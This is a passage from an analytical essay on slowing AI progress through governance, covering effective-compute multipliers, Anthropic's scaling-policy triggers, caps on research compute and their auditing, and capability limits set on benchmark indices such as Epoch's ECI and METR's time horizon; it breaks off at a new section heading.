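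$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{(q-p)/q}$$

If *p* and *q* are equal, *C* drops out and *f* is constant, which is the assumption behind effective compute. If the new method improves faster with scale, *f* keeps rising. With *p* = 0.075 and *q* = 0.1, for example, every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the gain ten times larger, even if nobody invents anything new.

How much progress there seems to be depends on the choice of reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Under a cap on effective compute, a company that could choose its own reference could report almost any growth rate it wanted.

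If most past gains appeared only because training runs kept getting bigger, a flat FLOP limit would also stop much of the growth in the ninefold example. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the Gundlach results, puts the gains that don't depend on scale at only 2.6-fold over 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. At that rate, growth over two years under a flat limit would be about a fifth. But the limit would not prevent a sudden jump if somebody found a successor to the transformer that worked much better at the permitted scale.

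*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to make use of them. In that case, capability eventually stalls once compute stops growing. But the paper also offers another reading of the evidence, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit runs of the permitted size.

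The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but thin. For the comparison, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters, then extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. In the earlier version of their paper, they estimated the total gain at 6,930-fold, about twice the present figure. They ran no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning. Ho notes that capability rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. The Claude models of 2026 that led the field with less than 10²⁶ operations also support this view. A flat limit would probably allow less growth than the headline rates imply, but much more than a fifth in two years.

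### The same model, different multipliers

The multiplier also depends on what counts as the same capability. Scher's method gives a separate rate for each score level, and at one level the rate is 30,000-fold a year. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that were a trend, it would be a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

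Even careful comparisons give different results on different tests. Ho reports that early reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, brought a gain worth about ten times as much training compute on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Pretraining loss would not reflect any of this gain. A company could truthfully report that the same model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP measured by loss and 10²⁷ FLOP measured by science questions. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark, which raises its apparent efficiency on that benchmark more than its usefulness elsewhere.

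A cap on effective compute would therefore have to name a reference method, a scale and a test.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The policy did not cap effective compute, but Anthropic said it would pause training if the tests showed warning signs and its safeguards weren't ready.

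The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvement in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. In practice, Anthropic would track a capability measure such as loss on a test set. If a new model's loss was as low as the old methods would have reached with four times the compute, the company had to test it.

Anthropic paired the fourfold interval between checks with a sixfold safety margin. It intended its tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning at one check, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next check and still be below that level.

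Anthropic later estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The estimate is the product of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for improvements after pretraining. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes a little under five months, so on average the three-month calendar rule would have been triggered first.

The margin proved harder to apply than the trigger. In October 2024, Anthropic reported on the update page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had finished its latest tests three days late. More seriously, it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had used rough predictions and past observations instead. That month's revised policy dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the calendar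 interval to six months, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explicitly defined the fourfold rise in terms of performance. A model counted as "notably more capable" if it improved on automated tests in risky domains by as much as a fourfold increase in the baseline model's training compute would bring. A footnote called the measurement an open research question. Anthropic measured fine-tuning and other later improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise metric for their effect.

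The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 no longer includes the fourfold trigger. Under this version, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Effective compute appears only in a footnote, to illustrate what doubling the pace of progress would mean. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute rises ninefold, and in a year at double the pace it would rise 81-fold. Anthropic uses that doubling of pace to help decide whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI research, but admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

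### Could an outsider calculate it in advance?

An inspector can work out the FLOP of a planned run in advance, but software efficiency describes how well a method works, and somebody has to try the method to find that out.

The inspector could skip this step by applying one industry-wide multiplier. That would be simple, but it would treat a company with excellent methods the same as one that needs 61 times as much compute for the same result.

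Small trial runs would be more informative. The company would train one series of small models with its new method and another with a fixed reference method, and the inspector would extrapolate both sets of results to the planned size. This could give an estimate of the new method's gain before the main run starts. But the inspector would need access to the company's code, data and chips, and would have to trust the extrapolation. A method that helps mainly at large scale might show little gain in the trials.

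The remaining option is to measure the model itself, as Anthropic did, and convert the result into FLOP. Effective compute measured this way is a capability test. It has one practical advantage over testing the finished model, because an inspector can read the loss partway through a training run and stop the run. But expressing the result in FLOP makes it look more like a physical count than it is.

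A legislature that wanted to avoid testing models could write a falling FLOP limit into law. If it assumed that efficiency triples each year, it would lower a limit of 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. If efficiency actually rose tenfold a year, a run at the new limit would have 11 times the intended effective compute. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same run would have less than half the intended amount. The legislature would still have to test the resulting models to learn how fast efficiency had risen.

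## Would a limit on research compute slow progress?

Final training runs take up only a small part of a company's research compute. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts research compute at about ten times that of the final runs, though the ratio comes from one estimate for one company in one year. The rest of the research compute goes into experiments, training data and AI agents that do research. A cap on all research compute would restrict the search for better methods, unlike a cap on single training runs. Lifland argues that restricting this search makes pacing much more effective, because a rule that only delays training runs lets unused methods accumulate until the runs resume.

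### Capping a share of the chips

The most detailed proposal comes from Larsen and Dean. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. They would also move computing away from capability research until it took up no more than a fixed share. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with a hypothetical company:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
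|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not raise capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds into training counts as capability work, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. The example's starting point is fairly realistic. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's published figures that paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, the same ratio as in the example.

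Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period when AI systems do AI research and progress becomes much faster. They expect a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

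An earlier version, which AI Futures Project published in August, instead set minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies spent all of it on capability, and would rise once the system worked. Companies would also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, since the customers' share could otherwise end up helping research. The government would measure capability and adjust the shares over time.

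Calero would limit the quantity of research compute, not its share. Each company would have a hard annual cap and pay a tax that rises steeply as it approaches the cap. A separate ceiling on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. The hard cap is for dangers that appear suddenly once capability passes some level, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually. The tax lets the most valuable research continue, but it slows companies less as AI becomes more profitable and they become willing to pay more. A company could earn a larger allowance by showing regulators that it could manage faster growth safely.

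### How much would a tenfold cut slow progress?

A company that lost nine tenths of its research compute would at first progress at a tenth of its old pace, but part of the lost speed would come back. A short derivation shows why. It treats AI progress as one continuous training run and measures capability by effective compute, *E*. Each year the company adds *T* training operations, and each operation is worth *S*, the software efficiency of that date:

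$$\frac{dE}{dt} = TS, \qquad g = \frac{1}{E}\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{TS}{E}$$

Here *g* is the growth rate of capability. A new method makes later operations more valuable but doesn't improve the ones already in the model, so *S* multiplies this year's training and not the accumulated total.

Software efficiency grows through research:

$$g_S = \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,\frac{C^a}{S^b}$$

*C* is research compute and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* is the elasticity of research effort to compute. With *a* = 0.6, ten times as much compute produces about four times as much useful research, because people and ideas don't increase with it. The exponent *b* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With *b* = 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency makes the next 1% improvement about 1.7 times as hard.

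If a cap cuts all research compute by a factor of *k* and holds it there, *C* and *T* both fall by that factor. The company still has its best model and all its methods, so *E* and *S* don't change on the day of the cut. But it adds new training at only 1/*k* of the old rate, so *g* immediately falls by a factor of *k*, which means a tenfold cut in compute slows progress tenfold.

Software progress slows less, because research effort falls by *k*<sup>*a*</sup>, a factor of about four when *k* = 10. Methods now improve faster than the model grows, so each year's smaller training becomes more valuable relative to what is already in the model. The growth rate *g* therefore rises again until capability and software efficiency grow at the same rate.

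To find where it settles, compare the capped company with an uncapped one when both have reached the same capability. Let *N* be the ratio of the uncapped company's growth rate to the capped company's. Rearranging the first equation gives *S* = *gE*/*T*. At equal *E*, the capped company has a growth rate lower by *N* and training lower by *k*, so its software efficiency must be *k*/*N* times as high. It has reached the same capability with less computing and better methods. But it has also used up more of the easy ideas, which slows its software progress by a further (*k*/*N*)<sup>*b*</sup>. Multiplying the two effects gives

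$$N = k^a\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = k^{(a+b)/(1+b)}$$

With *k* = 10, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the exponent is 1.4/1.8 and *N* is about 6. Research effort falls by a factor of 4, and the shortage of easy ideas accounts for another factor of 1.5. Suppose an uncapped company would multiply its effective compute tenfold in a year. The capped company's effective compute would grow by about 26% a year just after the cut, and about 47% a year once its growth had recovered.

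The lasting slowdown would be about 4 if ideas didn't get harder to find at all (*b* = 0), and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely quickly. Simulations with the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of how AI speeds up its own development, give a median slowdown of about 6 for a tenfold cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The model's value for *a* comes from a poll of AI researchers' opinions. If *a* were 0.4, the formula would give a slowdown of 4.6.

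The recovery is also slow. If software efficiency was growing tenfold a year at the time of the cut, the capped company would progress at about an eighth of the normal pace after one year and a seventh after two. A domestic cap might last only about that long before China caught up, so the initial slowdown may matter more than the final one. The assumption of a continuous training run also favours the capped company, because companies sometimes have to train a new design from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

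### Cutting a share of a growing supply

The actual proposals involve smaller cuts. Reducing research from 66% of a company's computing to 15% is a cut by a factor of 4.4. Gan uses a simpler rule than the one in the derivation and assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of research compute. Under that rule, halving research's share of computing reduces the pace to about 71% of normal.

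| Estimate of the slowdown | Share halved | Share cut from 66% to 15% | Share cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8 | 1.7× | 3.2× | 6.0× |
| Gan's square-root rule | 1.4× | 2.1× | 3.2× |

The derivation gives larger figures because it reduces training in direct proportion to the cut, while the square-root rule applies one exponent to all research compute.

These figures compare a capped company with an uncapped one that has the same total number of chips, and a cap on the share used for research lets that total grow. In Gan's scenario, an uncapped company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Halving the research share would delay the end of that period by 7.5 months if the company bought no more chips. If its computing power doubled every six months, the delay would be only 4.1 months, because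 the company would have far more chips by the later stages.

Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that rate, a company that cut research from 66% to 15% of its compute would have as much research compute after 13 months as it had before the cap. Its research compute would then grow as fast as an uncapped company's, but stay 13 months behind. Capping research at a fixed share of compute therefore delays growth more than it limits it. Calero's cap on the yearly quantity of research compute would keep limiting research until a regulator raised the cap.

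The proposals also combine two changes, less capability research and more safety research, and a company could make the second without the first. Gan considers taking the computing for safety research from customers instead. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, using customers' computing for extra safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. The best plan tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. The 75% comes from AI Futures Project's worked example, and the scenario assumes that the danger ends once the most capable AI exists. The comparison also changes when capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's computing, because cutting it then loses less time. Gan puts one leading company above that level.

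### Compute growth and longer tasks

The derivation assumes values for *a* and *b*, but past growth also provides evidence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially over that period.

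Their model is close to the one above. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments but get harder to find. If compute and time horizon have both grown at constant rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of research compute would halve that of time horizon. In a variant that also counts human researchers, whose numbers keep growing, the growth rate of time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

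As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. Time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute on a logarithmic scale, over about four orders of magnitude. After an adjustment for models that had not divided their compute well between model size and training text, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the families. The team doesn't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

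They then used OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The model implies that a cap has to restrain growth in research compute to have a lasting effect on the growth of time horizon. A one-off cut in the share would cause a delay, but growth would then return to its earlier rate if the company kept buying chips as before. If a ceiling stopped research compute from growing, time horizon would eventually stop growing too.

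### Innovations that took little computing

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the best reason to doubt that compute caps slow the search for ideas. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. Many of the innovations had taken very little compute.

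| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up the step that relates tokens to one another | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the training of one model over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

A single H100 running at half its peak speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in less than a day. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A cap of half that number would have ruled out only about half of the innovations for which hardware figures exist. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have ruled out about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

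However, among innovations that took a significant amount of computing to find, the number of operations needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in a large model. They also leave out the secret methods of leading companies and everything after pretraining. The totals therefore probably understate how much compute research needs. But researchers with plentiful compute had little reason to save it, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

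### What divides the estimates

Separating training from research resolves part of the disagreement. Barnett counts how many ideas people could have found under a cap, but a company also needs compute to train a model that uses them. Even if compute made no difference to research (*a* = 0), the formula with *b* = 0.8 would give a slowdown of 2.8 for a tenfold cut, because the company could do only a tenth as much training with its better methods. The slowdown would vanish only if ideas also didn't get harder to find.

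The catalogue also gives every innovation the same weight, though half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The move to transformers, one of the two changes behind most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, was among the innovations that took the least compute to discover. But its advantage grows with scale, so an idea that takes little compute to discover can still need a great deal of it to produce much benefit.

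The largest disagreement is about whether labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute one for the other. In its main model they are strong substitutes, so a company with fewer chips could make up much of the loss with more researchers. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, substitution is nearly impossible, and extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. The answer depends on which model is used, and the data on research compute and wages are limited. Whitfill and colleagues effectively assume the second case, since algorithmic progress in their main model depends on experimental compute alone.

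AI agents that do research need chips too, and under Larsen and Dean's definition, running them to improve a company's models counts towards the cap. A company therefore couldn't use an unlimited number of agents to make up for the experiments it can't run. It could hire more people or find ways to get more work out of each chip-hour, and the latter becomes easier as models improve.

The effect of a cap also depends on whose research it covers. The derivation describes a company that has to find its own improvements, but companies also learn from published papers and from one another. Calero notes that limits on each company may therefore not be enough, and that caps that affect only the leaders let other companies catch up. If half of a company's new methods came from outside the cap, its own research would matter less and *a* would in effect be lower.

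The evidence suggests that a tenfold cut in compute would slow a leading company severalfold, mainly because training would shrink along with research. The case for a large effect on ideas alone is weaker. A cut from 66% to 15% would probably slow the company by a factor of two or three at first, and by less as it bought more chips.

The cap may also slow progress at the wrong time. AI Futures Project points out that a cap set at a constant share adds most of the extra time at fairly low levels of capability. The group would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems are more useful for safety research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a compute cap as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Politics aside, it favours using both, because the cap works at once and the waiting period has more effect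 later.

### Which research counts as capability research?

A cap on capability research needs a boundary between that research and other work, and much research falls on both sides. To build better monitoring, for example, a team might study why a model loses track of long tasks. The same findings could help the company train a model that finishes more of those tasks.

Larsen and Dean define research compute broadly, counting any computing that raises capability, even if it also improves safety. This covers running experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI inside the company to support any of this work. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt computing to raise capability a great deal.

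Westover and Sheffield also prefer to count too much rather than too little, because they consider it a much smaller mistake to classify a harmless project as capability research than to exempt one that speeds up progress. They ignore jobs that take little computing, since these hardly affect the total. If auditors found the rules too hard to apply, the definition could drop its exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

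A wide definition of capability research is harder to get around, but it would also include some safety research, which would then have to share the same 15% with the company's most profitable work. A company under commercial pressure would probably cut the safety research first, although the proposal is partly meant to increase it.

AI Futures Project tries to avoid having to separate safety research from other research. It would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the computing they count as safety research. A company that used this computing to improve its models would then pay for the work but share the benefits with every competitor. The auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

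Publication could also make the research less useful. Safety teams need to study the company's newest models and code, and companies won't want to use these in work they have to publish. The group would therefore allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. Alternatively, auditors could estimate how much the company would gain by using the capability insights from its safety work, and adjust the minimum share accordingly.

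Even honest safety research raises capability somewhat. In its modelling, the group assumes that the 25% for safety would help capability as much as another 5% for capability research, doubling the effective share from 5% to 10%. For a company that started at 66%, the formula above then gives a slowdown of about 4 instead of 7.

Under Calero's suggested test, computing counts if the company controls it and the results help its research in some way. The test includes paid access to other companies' models, so it would cover a company that hired outside computing to generate its training data. Using AI in the finance department is a harder case, because it doesn't contribute to research directly but saves money that the company could spend on research.

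### Could an auditor check the share?

Larsen and Dean's system starts with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. Entries for research jobs also record the job's owner, code and data, and which agent or process started it, so that an auditor can trace a long chain of automated work back to its origin. Entries for customer use record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. They also include the conversation, unless the company has agreed to keep none of the customer's data.

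Companies already keep much of this information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates tracking compute by use as moderately to highly feasible, because companies monitor their computing closely to control costs and must reserve hardware months before a pretraining run. It identifies the main difficulty as sorting the uses into categories.

The next step is to convert all chips to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. New chips do far more work per hour than old ones, and the ratio depends on the job. A chip might be three times as fast as an H100 at serving customers but only twice as fast at training. A company that used the serving ratio for every job would count training on the new chips at one and a half times its true amount, and so overstate the share of its computing that goes to research. Companies would therefore have to publish their conversion ratios.

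Calero would count operations instead, arguing that chip-hours are easier to game and affect companies unevenly. But counting operations would miss some important research. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took a negligible number of operations, and several of those needed many chips for a short time. Counting chip-hours would at least show that the company had set the hardware aside.

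AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the exempt computing belonged under the cap, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

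According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the company used the logged computing as it reports and that it has no computing outside the log. Calero suggests roughly checking the first point by subtracting the computing that serves customers from all the computing the company owns and comparing the remainder with the research computing it reports.

Measurements on chips could help enforce a limit on research compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chips currently behave differently during training and inference, so an outsider can tell the two apart without reading the data. That difference may fade as training and inference become more alike. Separating them also wouldn't isolate research compute, since reinforcement learning and AI research agents both rely heavily on inference.

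To discourage false reports, Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. They would later move the disclosures to financial reports or a new law, where a false statement carries heavier penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully to protect themselves.

They don't think the basic version of the system is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. Nobody has yet tested this at a company operating under a cap. If the 6% means six percentage points of all the company's computing, a reported 15% could really be 21%. By the formula above, the slowdown would then be 2.4 instead of 3.2. A 15% cap would therefore still slow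 progress despite an error of that size, but the error would be larger than the entire 5% that the August version left for capability research.

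## Can the limit be set on test scores?

With a cap on test scores, regulators would not have to estimate how much capability a given set of chips produces. If a regulator could measure capability well, companies could use any chips and methods they liked, as long as their models improved no faster than the rule allowed. The draft SAFE AI Act would permit such a rule. The simplest version would limit how much the best score on one respected benchmark may rise each year.

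### Why one benchmark is not enough

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then score so close to full marks that the test can't measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A rule that let these scores rise by ten percentage points a year would no longer limit anything, because none of them can rise by more than two.

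Ten percentage points also mean different things at different heights. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here *s* is the score as a fraction of full marks, *C* is the model's capability, and *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model with *C* = *D* scores 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. To get from a score back to capability, a tester turns the formula round:

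$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With α = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the same ten-point rise in score takes very different gains in capability.

| Rise in score | Gain in capability needed |
|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 2.0 |
| 80% to 90% | 4.1 |
| 89% to 99% | 12.5 |

A yearly limit of ten percentage points would therefore allow six times as much growth near the top of the benchmark as in the middle. Errors in the capability estimate also grow near the top. If a few badly marked questions shift a score by one percentage point, the estimate moves by 0.2 at a score of 50%, but by 2 or more at 98%. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model. A score that is not yet close to the maximum gives a capability estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176, give or take 4.

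### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones can still distinguish models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Its statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index jointly estimates a capability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* and a slope for every benchmark. The difficulties come from the results of models that took several of the same tests.

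For example, in August 2025 GPT-5 mini, which has an index value of 142, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on an early version of FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.2, their difficulties would be about 136 and 149. The FrontierMath curve would then predict a score of 11% for the smaller GPT-5 nano, which has an index value of 139, compared with its actual score of 8%.

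Epoch AI's scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score. In principle, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, as a cap on the rate of growth would require.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, while non-reasoning models have gained only 6.

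The index can still rank the newest models, but several features make it awkward to use as a legal limit. Epoch refits the statistical model behind the index when new results arrive, so an AI model's value can change even if the AI model hasn't. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a value of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. If the law allowed five points of growth a year, that two-point difference would be 40% of the allowance. A statute would have to freeze one version of the index or say which revisions count.

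Perfect scores cause another problem. The S-curve never quite reaches 100%, so a score of 100% would imply infinite capability. The usual fix is to clip the score, replacing it with a slightly lower one. On a single curve with a slope of 0.2, clipping to 99% puts a model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% puts it 35 points above. The other benchmarks in the full index reduce this effect but do not remove it, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

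The equal spacing of the scale is also an assumption. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If someone stretched the upper part of the scale and adjusted the benchmark curves to match, the index would fit the scores equally well and rank the models in the same order, but growth would look faster. A cap on the rate of growth therefore needs the distances between models to be right, and not only their order, which is all that a cap on the level of capability needs.

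A single number also hides differences between skills. Astra's value is 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A specialised model can have a low general value and still be very capable in its field. Epoch publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, and a regulator worried about hacking would do better to use that index.

### Time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, along a curve of this form:

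$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

*t* is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen. *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The formula is the S-curve again, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of human working time.

The horizon depends on the success rate that a rule sets. Solving the formula for 80% success gives a horizon of *h*/4<sup>1/β</sup>. With β = 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has a two-hour horizon at 80%. The two horizons double together if β stays constant, but a company could lengthen the 80% horizon alone by making its agent more reliable on short tasks.

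When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, growth of 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, compared with the seven months that Whitfill and colleagues report for 2019 to 2025. *General capability* notes that both measures showed an acceleration in 2024, which could come from a shared flaw, so they confirm each other less strongly than they seem to.

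A time horizon can also saturate, because METR can reliably locate the halfway point only if the agent it is testing fails some of the tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take people 16 hours, there are 20 of them, and β = 1. An agent with a 32-hour horizon would solve about 13 of the 20 on average, and an agent with a 64-hour horizon about 16. Luck could easily produce a difference of three tasks, so the test could miss a full doubling. To measure agents that can work for days, testers need tasks that take people weeks, and they need to pay people to do them. Until those tasks exist, any time horizon given for such an agent is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR has published a study of how such modelling assumptions affect its results, according to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*.

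### Could the data show a breach?

Consider a rule that the time horizon may double at most once a year. Epoch publishes an interval with each index value, so one way to try out the rule is to convert it into index points, at five points per doubling. These are the values and 90% intervals for four reasoning models that advanced the frontier:

| Model | Release date | Index value | 90% interval |
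|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

OpenAI gained 4.4 points in the four months between o1 and its successor, o3. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for the gain is about 2.4 to 6.7 points.

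Whether that breaks the rule depends on how the law counts time. If the allowance builds up evenly, OpenAI was allowed 1.6 points in four months, and even the low end of the interval exceeds that. If the law instead allows one doubling in any twelve months, at any speed, the limit is five points. The best estimate is just below that limit, but the interval includes values above and below it, so neither a regulator nor OpenAI could prove whether the company had complied.

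A comparison that starts earlier, from o1-mini to o3, settles the question. The score rose 10.4 points in seven months (interval roughly 8 to 14), which is more than one doubling by any reading. The evidence would be weaker against a competitor that had improved more slowly. From o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the frontier rose by 2.0 points, but the interval for that gain includes zero.

So the index can detect a company growing at almost three times the permitted pace, possibly within a few months. Small breaches take far longer to detect. With an error of about two points on each comparison, a company that grew by six points a year instead of five would be over the limit for about two years before the excess was larger than the error. By then, it might have released several more generations of models.

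The independence assumption probably makes the intervals too wide, since both models took some of the same tests and share errors in the difficulty of those tests. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version of the index that can compare two models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The conversion to doublings adds error in the other direction. If a doubling took six points instead of five, o3 would be further below the yearly limit.

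Writing the rule in hours instead of points would not help if the uncertainty intervals were wide. Suppose the interval for each model's time horizon runs from half the central estimate to double it. Each estimate then has an error of one doubling in either direction, and the difference between two independent estimates has an error of √2, or about 1.4, doublings. The measured horizon would have to rise by 2.4 doublings, more than fivefold, to show that the true horizon had more than doubled.

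### When scores and ability part

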